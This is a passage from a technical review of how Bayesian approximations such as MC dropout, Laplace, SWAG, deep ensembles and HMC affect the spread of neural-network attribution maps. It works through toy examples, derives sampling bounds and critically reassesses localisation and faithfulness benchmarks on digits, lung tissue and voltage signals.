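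Pasting in the sheep is a real intervention, but an incomplete test. A sheep is reasonable evidence for a farm under almost any strategy, and the answers of the four networks that were already right could not reveal whether the sheep affected them less. Comparing how much the farm score rose in each group would be more informative, as would pasting in an unrelated object of the same size.

Grinwald and colleagues also measured how diverse the pictures were. Across 100 sets of networks, this diversity correlated with the average uncertainty of the predictions (0.83). By their measure, the Laplace approximation had the least diverse features, followed by MultiSWAG and then MC dropout at increasing rates. This ranking is uncertain because they trained a separate comparison network for each approximation, so the distances don't share a common scale.

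In their experiment, network width affected how much strategies differed between modes. They fitted MultiSWAG to versions of one architecture with 0.2 to 10 times the usual number of channels, and drew 100 networks from each of its ten Gaussians. As the networks became wider, the features differed less between Gaussians and more within them. In the widest networks, the groups from different Gaussians overlapped and their pictures were hard to tell apart. They found the same trend on three image data sets. Separate modes in a wide network can therefore correspond to much the same learned features, even when their weights are not just reorderings of each other.

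### Newer tools

Software can make it easier to test how much the clusters depend on the settings. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, present three connected packages that compute attribution maps, run analyses such as SpRAy, and display the clusters interactively. They built the packages for many inputs to one network, but the clustering stage could equally take the maps of many networks for one input. The software stores intermediate results, so users can change k or the number of clusters without recomputing the maps.

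The packages also support prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which group predictions by the relevance of features in a network's hidden layers instead of the relevance of input pixels. PCX could therefore group two maps that highlight different parts of the same object. However, the symmetry of the weights complicates using it across posterior samples. With MC dropout, the fifth channel of a layer is the same channel in every sample, because all the samples come from one trained network. In a deep ensemble, the fifth channel of one network may correspond to the twelfth of another, or to none, so one would have to match the channels before comparing their relevance.

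## How much depends on the way the posterior is approximated?

Two approximate posteriors fitted to the same training data can give similar predictions but very different attribution maps. MC dropout, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and (usually) variational inference produce networks close to one trained solution, while deep ensembles and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can reach several solutions.

### How each method produces a network

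MC dropout starts from the trained weight matrix W* of each layer. As Grinwald and colleagues write it, a sample is

W = W* · diag(z)

where each entry of z is randomly 0 or 1. A zero removes every connection from one unit. The remaining weights keep their trained values, apart from a common rescaling, so no sample contains a connection that training didn't produce.

The Laplace approximation expands the log of the posterior to second order around the trained weights Ŵ. The first-order term vanishes because Ŵ is a maximum, which leaves a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the curvature is high and wide where it is low. For a network with 25.6 million weights, H has about 650 trillion entries, so researchers keep only its diagonal or use a Kronecker-factored version (KFAC), which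 builds the curvature of each layer from smaller matrices. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) uses the diagonal version because it needs only the finished network and one pass over the training data.

Variational inference replaces ordinary training with fitting a distribution q to the posterior p(W | D). The researcher picks a family of distributions, commonly an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts the means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p(W | D)). A sampled weight is then μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ, with εᵢ drawn from a standard Gaussian. Learning a mean and a standard deviation for each weight typically doubles the number of parameters. The divergence is large if q gives probability to weights that are very improbable under the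 posterior, but leaving out an entire peak increases it relatively little. A single Gaussian therefore tends to fit only one peak.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) continues training after convergence, with a high or cyclical learning rate, and fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during this phase. It needs the weights from this phase, so a finished network alone isn't enough. MultiSWAG repeats the procedure from several random starts and counts every Gaussian equally, whatever the posterior probability of its region. A deep ensemble also reaches several solutions but takes only one network from each.

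Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a frictionless particle on a surface with height

U(W) = −log p(D | W) − log p(W)

The algorithm gives the particle a random momentum v, simulates its motion in small steps, and compares the total energy E = U(W) + ½|v|² before and after. It accepts the new weights with probability min(1, exp(E_old − E_new)) and otherwise records the old ones again. The evidence cancels in this comparison. If run for long enough, the chain visits each region in proportion to its exact posterior probability, but it can take extremely long to cross from one peak to another. Each step also needs the gradient over the whole training set. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi describe such methods as too computationally demanding for their network.

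### One posterior, six answers

The network f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is simple enough to compare most of these methods by hand. Give each weight a Gaussian prior with variance ½, and let the training data be 98 examples with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and target 1, with an assumed noise variance of 1. The posterior is then exactly Gaussian, and its precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance) is

Λ = [100, 98; 98, 100]

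Each diagonal entry is 98 plus 2, and the 2 comes from the prior. At the input (1, 1), the gradient-times-input map is (w₁, w₂) and the output is w₁ + w₂. The table gives the standard deviations of the output and of the difference between the two scores, w₁ − w₂. The second standard deviation measures how much the networks differ in the relative weight they give the two inputs.

| Method | Spread of the output | Spread of the difference in scores |
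|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, or a long HMC run | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Laplace with the full covariance | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Diagonal Laplace, or variational inference with independent weights | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| MC dropout on the inputs, rate ½ | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Deep ensemble, starting weights drawn from the prior, no weight decay | 0 | 1.00 |
| Deep ensemble with weight decay | 0 | 0 |

The exact variance of each weight is 100/(100² − 98²), or about 0.25. The diagonal methods ignore the off-diagonal 98s and give 1/100. A distribution with independent weights can't represent the long, narrow ridge along which w₁ rises as w₂ falls, so the fitted distribution is narrow enough to fit inside it. This makes the disagreement about the evidence seven times too small. Someone who checked only the predictions could miss this, because the output spread is 0.14 instead of 0.10, which looks like a tolerable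 error.

With dropout on the inputs, the best trained weights are (⅓, ⅓). The four masks then give the maps (⅔, ⅔), (⅔, 0), (0, ⅔) and (0, 0) with equal probability. The outputs range from 0 to 1⅓, although every training example had the target 1. A thousand more examples of the same kind would not narrow this spread, because the dropout rate sets it.

In the ensemble, x₁ always equals x₂, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its random starting value. Drawing the starting weights from the prior happens to reproduce the exact spread of 1.00. Drawing them with a hundredth of that variance would give 0.10, and adding weight decay would pull every member to the same solution. Members of a deep ensemble usually end up in different places even with weight decay, because the loss of a deep network has many minima. Still, where the data leave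 the evidence undetermined, the initialisation and regularisation can determine how diverse the maps look.

### What a retrained network would do

Sampling dropout masks from one network can't show how much the explanations depend on the way the posterior is approximated. In the ImageNet examples, Bykov and colleagues use a pretrained VGG16. The standard VGG16 has dropout only between its last, fully connected layers, so all its posterior samples share the same 13 convolutional layers. When the union map adds a tiger cat's whiskers to its eyes and nose, the samples differ only in how they combine one fixed set of visual features. A second training run could learn other features. For lung tissue, Bykov and colleagues also put dropout among the convolutional layers, which lets a sample lose features but not gain new ones.

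A Gaussian around one solution has a similar limit, though its samples can differ more than one might expect. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi show three networks from a Laplace approximation that all correctly classify a voltage signal as "Flicker+Sag", but the networks' maps disagree about whether the flicker, the sag or both support that answer. Variation near one solution can therefore be enough to show that a single map is fragile. Even if the maps agree, a different solution may still rely on something else.

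Deep ensembles directly show how explanations vary when a network is retrained, but the frequency of an explanation across training runs need not equal its posterior probability. A solution that gradient descent finds easily could appear in most runs even if the exact posterior gives it little weight. The training frequencies are arguably more useful to a hospital that will retrain its model next year, but someone who wants to know which explanations the data and the prior support needs the posterior.

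A method can produce more variation without approximating the posterior better. Dropout gave the most diverse features in Grinwald and colleagues' comparison, but at a dropout rate of 25% its averaged predictions had a test accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 55.7% at a rate of 5%, 55.6% for the ordinary network and 56.6% for MultiSWAG. Part of the extra diversity probably comes from networks that perform worse.

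Missing the other solutions may also matter less in wide networks. Grinwald and colleagues found that MultiSWAG's gain in accuracy over a single SWAG Gaussian was largest at the standard width and shrank as the network became wider, which is consistent with the growing overlap between the features of separate solutions. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the solutions' attribution maps for a given photograph would also become more similar.

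### A width chosen to match the predictions

The Laplace approximation is supposed to take its width from the training data. In practice the raw result can be unusable. For their small network of voltage disturbances, Chen and colleagues used the precision

Λ = sF + δI

where F is the diagonal Fisher information, an estimate of curvature from squared gradients, and δ = 100 is the precision of the prior. Taking the posterior at face value would mean s = 1. They needed s = 1.75 × 10¹⁰, which they chose so that the confidence of the sampled networks matched the confidence observed on validation data. For a weight whose precision comes mainly from the curvature, this divides the standard deviation by about 132,000.

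Chen and colleagues conclude that the raw diagonal Fisher underestimates the curvature. This is probably because the network assigns probabilities close to 1 to the classes it predicts. For two classes, the Fisher information contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. The loss then looks nearly flat at the trained weights, although a moderate change to them would spoil the predictions.

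Chen, Yu and Muttaqi had to make a similar correction for a larger network on the same kind of signal, with s = 10¹¹ and a prior precision of 10⁵. They say the weight penalty used in training implies the prior precision, but they chose its value from a grid by matching the accuracy and predictive entropy of sampled networks to those of the trained one. That value limits the standard deviation of each weight to about 0.003, compared with 0.1 in the other fit.

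Tuning of this kind is reasonable if one wants good predictive uncertainty, but it does not necessarily make the uncertainty of the explanations correct. In the two-feature example, rescaling the diagonal Laplace approximation can give the output exactly the right spread of 0.10, but the difference in scores then also has a spread of 0.10, a tenth of the correct value. No single scale factor can correct both spreads, because the distribution has the wrong shape.

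### A bound on the error

Chen and colleagues separate two sources of error. Let P be the ideal explanation distribution and Q the one from the approximate posterior. Take S independent maps from Q, and let γ be a summary that turns a map into a number and never changes by more than the distance between two maps. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ (δ is now the accepted chance of failure),

|average of γ over the S maps − its expected value under P| ≤ W₁(P, Q) + D · √(ln(2/δ) / 2S)

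Here D is the largest possible distance between two maps. The Wasserstein distance W₁(P, Q) is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn Q into P. Suppose P gives probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 to the maps (6, −2, 0) and (0, 0, 4), and Q gives each of them 0.5. Turning Q into P means moving a probability of 0.2 from the second map to the first. The maps are √56 ≈ 7.5 apart, so W₁ is about 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5.

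The proof bounds the error by the distance from the sample average to the expected value under Q, plus the distance from that expected value to the one under P. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of quantities with a limited range, bounds the first distance. The second is at most W₁, because moving a map changes γ by no more than the length of the move.

For the mean map, one wants all the scores to be accurate at once. If each score has a range of length C, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of one feature misses its expected value by more than e with probability at most 2 exp(−2Se²/C²). Adding up this probability over d features and setting the total equal to δ gives a sampling term of

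C · √(ln(2d/δ) / 2S)

For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784. With scores from 0 to 1, 100 samples and 95% confidence, the term is √(ln(31,360)/200) ≈ 0.23. This guarantee is weak, since a pixel with a mean score of 0.4 could have a true value anywhere from 0.17 to 0.63 even if the approximate posterior were perfect. Reducing the term to 0.05 takes 2,071 samples. For the voltage signals, which have 640 time points, the term is about 0.50 with the 20 samples that Chen and colleagues drew from their Laplace approximation. With the five members of their deep ensemble it is 1.01, which is uninformative because two scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

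Such loose guarantees are compatible with Bykov and colleagues' experience that 100 samples are enough. Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which a score is 0 in half the networks and 1 in the other half. If a score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of its mean over 100 samples is 0.01.

The bound doesn't cover percentiles. For continuous scores, by elementary probability, the fifth-lowest of 100 sampled scores falls between the 1.6th and 9.9th percentiles of Q in 95% of repetitions. An intersection map from 100 samples therefore shows the 5th percentiles only roughly.

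To test how much the number of samples matters, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi computed the share of relevance that the 5th percentile map placed on the disturbed part of the signal. It was 0.686 with 10 samples and 0.690 with 200. But with 10 samples the "5th percentile" is the minimum, which on average lies near the 9th percentile of Q. The small change shows that this score, averaged over many signals, is insensitive to the exact percentile, though the maps of individual signals could still change visibly.

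None of this reduces W₁(P, Q), which does not depend on the number of samples. A thousand maps from the diagonal approximation in the two-feature example would give a very stable estimate of a spread that is far too small.

### Why a small error in the weights can be a large error in the maps

Approximate weights that are close to the right ones can still give gradient maps that are far from the right ones wherever a ReLU switches. In the earlier network f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + b), the gradient at the input (1, 1) switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1) when b becomes positive. Moving b from −0.001 to +0.001 changes the output by only 0.001, but it moves the map by √2.

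The Gaussian posterior for b in that example has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, which gives each map a probability of 50%. An approximation with the correct standard deviation but a mean of 0.01 gives (0, 1) a probability of 84%. The Wasserstein distance between the two explanation distributions is 0.34 · √2 ≈ 0.48, although the average output is off by less than 0.01.

Chen and colleagues handle this by pairing weights from the exact posterior with weights from the approximate one. For some pairs, typically those with the same active ReLUs, the maps differ by at most L times the distance between the weights. For the others, they assume the worst possible difference, D. This gives

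W₁(P, Q) ≤ L · (average weight distance, counting only the first kind of pair) + D · (probability of the second kind)

A good approximation in the ordinary sense makes the first term small, but the second term is small only if, in addition, few pairs fall on opposite sides of a switch.

The problem depends on the attribution method. Occlusion compares outputs, and a ReLU network's output changes continuously with its weights, so occlusion maps don't jump. In the example, the occlusion map is (−b, 0) for negative b and (0, b) for positive b, so it passes through (0, 0) without a jump. Occlusion scores based on class probabilities also have a limited range, so D is finite. Raw gradients are unbounded under a Gaussian distribution over the weights, so the bound applies to them only if the scores are clipped.

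The linearised Laplace approximation, a variant that needs less computation, also removes the jumps, but for a different reason. It replaces the network by its first-order expansion in the weights, which gives a Gaussian predictive distribution without any sampling. Chen and colleagues suggest it for real-time monitoring and point out that such methods include no procedure for carrying the uncertainty over to explanations. If the map is the gradient of the linearised network, it is a linear function of Gaussian weights, so its distribution is also Gaussian and can't have two separate clusters. With b trained to −0.001, the linearised network would give (1, 0) in every sample.

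### Bands that cover further draws

The sampled scores of a feature also give a range for the next one. Sort S scores from lowest to highest and take the band from the kth to the lth. If a new score comes from the same source and ties don't occur, the band contains it with probability

(l − k) / (S + 1)

The S scores divide the number line into S + 1 gaps, and the new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Of these gaps, l − k lie inside the band. This argument works for any shape of distribution, as long as the scores are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrive carries no information. With 100 samples, the band from the 5th to the 95th score has a coverage of 90/101, or 89%. With a deep ensemble of five, even the band from the lowest to the highest score covers a sixth member only two times in three, and reaching 90% coverage requires 19 members. These figures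 apply to each feature separately, so a new map will often fall outside the band for at least one feature.

Chen and colleagues tested the coverage of the bands on their voltage signals. For MC dropout and the Laplace approximation, they drew 40 maps per signal, built the bands from 20 and checked them against the other 20. For the ensemble, they built the band from four members and checked it against the fifth.

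| Method | Nominal level | Expected coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 50% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| MC dropout | 90% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Laplace | 50% | 47.0% | 44.6% |
| Laplace | 90% | 83.1% | 81.7% |
| Deep ensemble, lowest to highest | 60% | 60.0% | 60.1% |

The expected coverage for the first two methods is below the nominal level because percentiles estimated from only 20 maps lie too close together. The small shortfall for the Laplace approximation is surprising because independent draws should be exchangeable. It could be due to chance if all the signals shared the same 40 networks, since an unusual set of 20 would then affect every band.

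A good result in this test is not evidence that Q resembles P, because the held-out maps also come from Q. An approximation that puts all its probability on one network has bands of zero width and 100% coverage. The diagonal approximation in the two-feature example would also pass. Its 90% band for one score extends about 0.16 either side of the mean and would contain about 90% of further draws from the approximation, but only 26% of the scores from the exact posterior. Chen and colleagues say that the test doesn't compare the bands with a true posterior. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi call percentile maps with such bands "confidence-calibrated", which is accurate only for further draws from the same Laplace approximation.

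The test has more practical meaning for a deep ensemble because each held-out member is a separately trained network. The observed 60.1% is how often the score from one more training run falls between the lowest and highest scores from four others.

### Checking against a reference

Judging an approximation requires a reference closer to the exact posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used exhaustive HMC as a reference for deep ensembles. According to Chen and colleagues, the comparison used two measures. Predictive agreement is the share of test inputs for which both methods favour the same class, and total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities.

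Both measures concern averaged outputs, so they can't detect the kind of error in the two-feature example. There the exact posterior and the diagonal approximation have the same average output, about 0.99, but their maps have very different spreads. Close agreement with HMC on predictions would therefore only indirectly support an explanation distribution.

One could test this directly by computing attribution maps for the HMC samples and estimating W₁(P, Q) from the two sets of maps. Even two finite sets drawn from the same distribution lie some distance apart, so one would compare the estimate with the distance between maps from two separate HMC runs. The network in Chen and colleagues' main experiments would be a natural place to start because its layer sizes imply only about 3,700 parameters.

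Researchers can compare how much the maps vary even without a reference. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) combined several uncertainty methods with several attribution methods and computed the coefficient of variation of the scores. They found low uncertainty for Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that passes only positive values back through each ReLU. Chen and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that gradient explanations vary substantially between ensemble members.

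A low coefficient of variation doesn't by itself make Guided Backpropagation more trustworthy. If a feature's gradient is +1 in half the networks and −1 in the other half, the mean is zero and the coefficient is enormous. Keeping only positive values turns the scores into 1 and 0, which lowers the coefficient to 1 although the networks disagree as much as before. A method that ignored the network and returned the input image would have a coefficient of zero. A measure of map quality is therefore also needed, and Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro scored quality by inserting and deleting pixels.

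### How large the explained networks have been

Most of the evidence comes from small networks. Bykov and colleagues compared a deep ensemble, a KFAC Laplace approximation and MC dropout on LeNet, which has tens of thousands of parameters. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi used a network with about 164,000 parameters, going by its layer sizes. Computing one explanation from 100 posterior samples takes 7,400 runs of their network, because each sample needs one run on the intact signal and 73 with a segment removed.

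Bykov and colleagues used only MC dropout to explain VGG16, which is much larger, with about 138 million parameters. Grinwald and colleagues visualised whole classes by applying Laplace, dropout and MultiSWAG to a network of 25.6 million parameters, and MultiSWAG to one of 36.5 million.

The choice of network may change which approximation looks best. Chen and colleagues' deep ensemble located the disturbances better than a single map did in the network of 3,700 parameters. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi got better results from the Laplace approximation in the larger network, but they also summarised the maps differently. Chen and colleagues say their findings have yet to be tested on larger, heavily overparameterised models, whose posteriors are more complex.

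## Do these maps find the evidence better than a single map?

A localisation test checks whether an attribution map places relevance on the region known to hold the evidence, such as the digit in a picture. In three such tests, summaries of many sampled maps did better than a single network's map on some scores and worse on others. The scores measure different things, and in one test much of the apparent gain may come from how a score treats negative relevance.

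### What each score rewards

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, is the probability that a random pixel inside the region scores higher than a random pixel outside it, with ties counting half. The curve plots the share of the region's pixels above a threshold against the share of all other pixels above it, as the threshold moves down from the map's highest score. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5. Because only the order of the scores matters, a map can have an AUC of 1 even if it puts almost as much relevance on each outside pixel as on each inside one.

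Relevance mass accuracy measures concentration:

mass accuracy = positive relevance inside the region / positive relevance in the whole map

A map with the same positive score at every pixel gets a value equal to the fraction of the image that the region covers. A map with only one positive pixel gets 1 if that pixel is inside the region, even if the map misses most of the object.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two sets of points. Chen and colleagues take the L highest-scoring points of a map, where L is the number of points in the true region. If k of them lie inside the region,

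IoU = k / (2L − k)

An IoU of 0.33 therefore means that half of the chosen points are in the right place.

Suppose a picture has 16 pixels, four of which belong to the object. Map A gives one object pixel a score of 10, the other three object pixels −1, and every background pixel 0. Map B gives every object pixel 2 and every background pixel 1.

| Map | AUC | Mass accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
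| A: one strong pixel, the rest of the object negative | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| B: the whole object, with a lot of background | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Map A has a worse AUC than random scores because three quarters of the object ranks below the background. But its mass accuracy is perfect because that metric counts only positive relevance.

### Digits on random photographs

Bykov and colleagues used a data set in which each handwritten digit appears on a randomly chosen photograph. The photograph carries no information about the label, so an accurate network has to rely on the digit, which covers about a quarter of the image. They tested a deep ensemble, a Laplace approximation and MC dropout, with 100 LRP-ε maps for each of 10,000 images. They compared summaries of these maps with the map from the network with the mean weights. The ensemble has no such baseline, presumably because averaging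 the weights of separately trained networks rarely gives a working network.

| Map | Ensemble: AUC | Ensemble: mass | Laplace: AUC | Laplace: mass | Dropout: AUC | Dropout: mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Single network | – | – | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Intersection | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
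| Union | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| UAI+ | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

The plain mean does not beat the single map on either score. The union map has by far the highest AUC, but it puts more of its positive relevance on the background than the single map. With the ensemble and dropout, almost all the positive relevance in the intersection map falls on the digit. Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union map shows everything the network has learned about the object, and that a positive score in the intersection map very probably lies inside the object.

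The Laplace intersection map is an exception, with a mean mass accuracy of 0.78 and a standard deviation across images of 0.41. A quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.78 can't have a standard deviation above √(0.78 · 0.22) ≈ 0.41, and it reaches that limit only if nearly every value is 0 or 1. So the map was almost perfect for about 78% of the images and scored zero for the rest. The zeros most likely occur because those maps had no positive relevance and the program recorded the undefined ratio 0/0 as 0. If so, the Laplace intersection map is blank for about one image in five and as precise as the other maps on the rest.

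The single network's map puts 85% to 92% of its positive relevance on a quarter of the image, yet its AUC is barely better than chance. Most likely, about half of the digit's pixels have negative relevance and rank below the background, where scores are close to zero, as in map A. If half the digit's pixels were positive, half were negative and the background were exactly zero, the AUC would be 0.5. Replacing the negative scores with zero would raise it to 0.75, because the negative pixels would then tie with the background, and taking absolute values would raise it to 1. UAI+, which has no negative values, scores between 0.71 and 0.79. A single map with its negative scores removed might do about as well, but Bykov and colleagues don't report that comparison.

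### Does the union map find evidence or disagreement?

In all three columns, the AUCs of the union and intersection maps add up to about 1 (1.04 for the ensemble, 1.01 for Laplace and 1.03 for dropout). This suggests that the union map partly ranks pixels by how much their scores vary across networks. For Gaussian scores with mean m and standard deviation s, the two maps show m + 1.64s and m − 1.64s. Where s is much larger than m, the union map ranks pixels from most to least variable, and the intersection map reverses that order. Reversing a ranking turns an AUC of 0.87 into 0.13, so the two AUCs add up to 1.

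The sum alone is weak evidence, since two copies of the mean map, at 0.50 each, would also add up to 1. The individual scores are stronger evidence, because the union and intersection maps lie far from 0.5 on opposite sides, while the mean map lies in the middle. This is still an inference from average scores. Scoring the variance map on the same images would test it directly. If the variance map's AUC were also about 0.87, most of the union map's success would come from spread.

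Spread could locate the digit simply because pixels that matter to the networks' predictions get large scores, positive or negative, and large scores usually vary more than scores near zero. A union map would then correctly show which areas are relevant to those predictions. But a red pixel could be evidence against the digit for half the networks, so a high AUC wouldn't justify reading the map as showing supporting evidence.

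### Cancer cells in lung tissue

The second benchmark uses 22,302 image patches from 200 cases of non-small-cell lung cancer at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Bykov and colleagues trained a VGG16 network with dropout on 17,884 of the patches to tell cancer from healthy tissue, and it classified 87.0% of the test patches correctly. Pathologists had marked individual cancer cells with points on some of the cancer patches. The benchmark measured how well each map ranked the marked cells above everything else.

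| Map | AUC | Standard deviation across images |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.653 | 0.171 |
| Mean | 0.664 | 0.171 |
| 1st percentile | 0.596 | 0.173 |
| 5th percentile (intersection) | 0.614 | 0.174 |
| 25th percentile | 0.654 | 0.172 |
| 50th percentile | 0.682 | 0.171 |
| 75th percentile | 0.703 | 0.172 |
| 95th percentile (union) | 0.718 | 0.169 |
| 99th percentile | 0.720 | 0.168 |

The AUC rises with each increase in percentile, so the advantage of high percentiles is unlikely to be due to chance in choosing the best of seven. Spread can't be the whole explanation, because the intersection and union AUCs add up to 1.33 and even the 1st percentile map ranks cancer cells better than chance. The networks must also agree on much of the evidence.

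The gain is small compared with the differences between images. The 99th percentile adds 0.067 to the single network's AUC, but the standard deviation across images is about 0.17. If the AUCs were normally distributed, about 18% of images would score below 0.5 with the single map, and about 10% with the 99th percentile map. A pathologist would still see many patches where the better map tends to score the marked cells lower than the rest of the patch. Bykov and colleagues do not report the number of annotated images or how much the gain varies between them, so we cannot tell whether the average gain is statistically reliable.

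The test also uses only patches that contain cancer. Bykov and colleagues recommend high percentiles for screening, where most tissue is healthy, so it matters a lot how much healthy tissue a union map would wrongly highlight. An AUC from cancer patches doesn't measure that, and the digit test suggests that a union map can put more relevance in the wrong place than a single map.

### Disturbances in a voltage signal

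For the power-line signals, the true region comes from the computer program that generated them, so Chen and colleagues know, without annotation, exactly which of the 640 time points contain a disturbance. They evaluated 7,500 disturbed signals in 15 classes, with a separate score for each of five test splits.

Eight of the classes turned out to be useless for comparing maps, because flicker and harmonics disturb nearly the whole signal. If a disturbance covers 639 of the 640 points, the worst possible map still has an IoU of 638/640, or 0.997. Nearly every method scored about 0.997 on these classes. Chen and colleagues therefore also report averages over the other seven, where the methods can differ:

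| Occlusion map | Mass accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.173 | 0.257 |
| Deep ensemble, mean | 0.147 | 0.299 |
| Laplace, mean | 0.165 | 0.257 |
| MC dropout, mean | 0.184 | 0.252 |

The ensemble's mean map raises the IoU by 0.042 (95% confidence interval 0.035 to 0.049). The share of chosen points that lie in the disturbed region rises from about 41% to 46%. The interval reflects only variation between the five test splits, which all use the same trained networks. Another set of five networks, or another baseline network, could give a different gain.

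Most of the gain comes from two classes. The IoU rises from 0.618 to 0.773 for swells (temporary rises in voltage) and from 0.005 to 0.104 for impulsive transients. It also rises from 0.291 to 0.364 for sags and slightly for spikes and notches, but falls for interruptions and oscillatory transients. Mean maps from the Laplace approximation and MC dropout barely differ from the single map, as in the digit test.

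The ensemble can improve the IoU even as its mass accuracy falls, because averaging can correct a ranking without concentrating the relevance. Suppose the disturbance covers only the first of three points, and two networks have the maps (4, 5, 0) and (4, 0, 5). Each map has its highest score on the wrong point, so each has an IoU of 0. Their mean is (4, 2.5, 2.5), which has an IoU of 1. The mass accuracy is 4/9 for both maps and for their mean.

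For non-negative maps, the mass accuracy of the mean map is an average of the members' mass accuracies, weighted by each map's total relevance. Chen and colleagues' description suggests that they took absolute values before averaging. If they did, averaging cannot explain the fall from 0.173 to 0.147, and the ensemble members must have placed a smaller share of their relevance on the disturbance than the baseline network did.

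### Which summary works best depends on the signs

Chen and colleagues also compared other summaries of the same ensemble. Their results for the seven classes differ sharply from those for digits:

| Summary of the ensemble | Mass accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.193 | 0.273 |
| 25th percentile | 0.182 | 0.282 |
| Median | 0.164 | 0.265 |
| 95th percentile | 0.135 | 0.251 |
| Variance | 0.110 | 0.102 |
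| Coefficient of variation | 0.163 | 0.142 |

Here the 5th and 25th percentile maps beat the single network on both scores. The mean map does not, and the 95th percentile map does worse than the single network on both. Chen and colleagues explain that the 5th percentile (here the lowest of five scores) keeps relevance in the core of a disturbance, where the networks agree, and loses it near the edges, where they don't. The use of absolute values probably explains part of the contrast with the digit test, because a high percentile can't gain by turning negative pixels positive when every score is already non-negative.

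The variance map locates the disturbance poorly in this test. This result counts against any general claim that spread shows where the evidence is, but it may not apply to digits, where the networks, the attribution method and the treatment of signs were all different. The voltage data also contain exceptions, such as interruptions, where the coefficient of variation has an IoU of 0.332, three times that of the mean map.

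The attribution method affected mass accuracy more than anything done with the posterior. With the same ensemble and the mean summary, switching from occlusion to LIME raised mass accuracy from 0.147 to 0.409 but lowered IoU from about 0.30 to 0.22. Occlusion removed 60 points at a time, a window much wider than a notch or an impulsive transient, so it spread relevance far beyond these short events.

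### Small changes to the signal

Chen and colleagues then distorted the signals slightly and recomputed the ensemble's maps, for 7,214 signals in all. For the seven classes, the results were:

| Distortion | Correlation of mean maps before and after | Change in IoU with the true region |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at 30 dB | 0.29 | −0.095 |
| Noise at 20 dB | 0.11 | −0.104 |
| Amplitude × 1.05 | 0.66 | +0.004 |
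| Amplitude × 0.95 | 0.70 | +0.020 |
| Shift by +4 points | 0.82 | −0.019 |
| Shift by −4 points | 0.82 | −0.004 |

At 30 dB the noise has only a thousandth of the signal's power, but it lowers the average IoU by more than twice the ensemble's gain over a single network. Changing the amplitude barely changes the average IoU, but it moves the relevance enough that the highest-scoring points before and after the change overlap with an IoU of only about 0.5. For the shifts, Chen and colleagues realigned the maps before comparing them, so a correlation of 0.82 reflects changes in the explanation beyond the shift itself. They didn't test the single network under the same distortions, so the experiment can't show whether averaging over networks makes an explanation more stable.

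### When the network relies on something else

All these scores assume that the network uses the evidence a person would use. In the either-or posterior, the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) each correctly describe their own network, but if the true region is x₁, a localisation test gives (1, 0) a mass accuracy of 1 and (0, 1) a mass accuracy of 0. If a network recognises horses by a watermark, a map that highlights the horse would score well even though it misidentifies the evidence the network uses.

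Experiments have also found the opposite error, a well-placed map that reveals little about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared maps before and after randomising a network's weights, and computed maps for networks trained on random labels. It concludes that visual inspection can favour methods that produce compelling pictures but are insensitive to the model and the data. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes one result in which many methods produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that classified digits no better than chance. Only two of the methods fully passed both checks.

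Gradient times input is prone to this because it multiplies each pixel's score by the pixel's own value. In an example in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the outline of a bird stays visible in the map no matter how many of the network's layers have random weights. LRP-ε is close to gradient times input in ReLU networks when ε is small. If a digit's strokes are brighter than most of the photograph behind them, multiplying by the input could by itself shift relevance onto the digit. Bykov and colleagues compare their maps with random scores, which have a mass accuracy of 0.25. Maps from networks with random weights would be a stricter control, because they would include the picture's own contribution.

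### Deletion tests with many networks

A faithfulness test checks a map against the network's own behavior. The deletion test removes features one step at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the class score after each step. If the map is right, the score falls quickly and the area under the score curve is small. The insertion test starts from a noisy image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map gives a large area.

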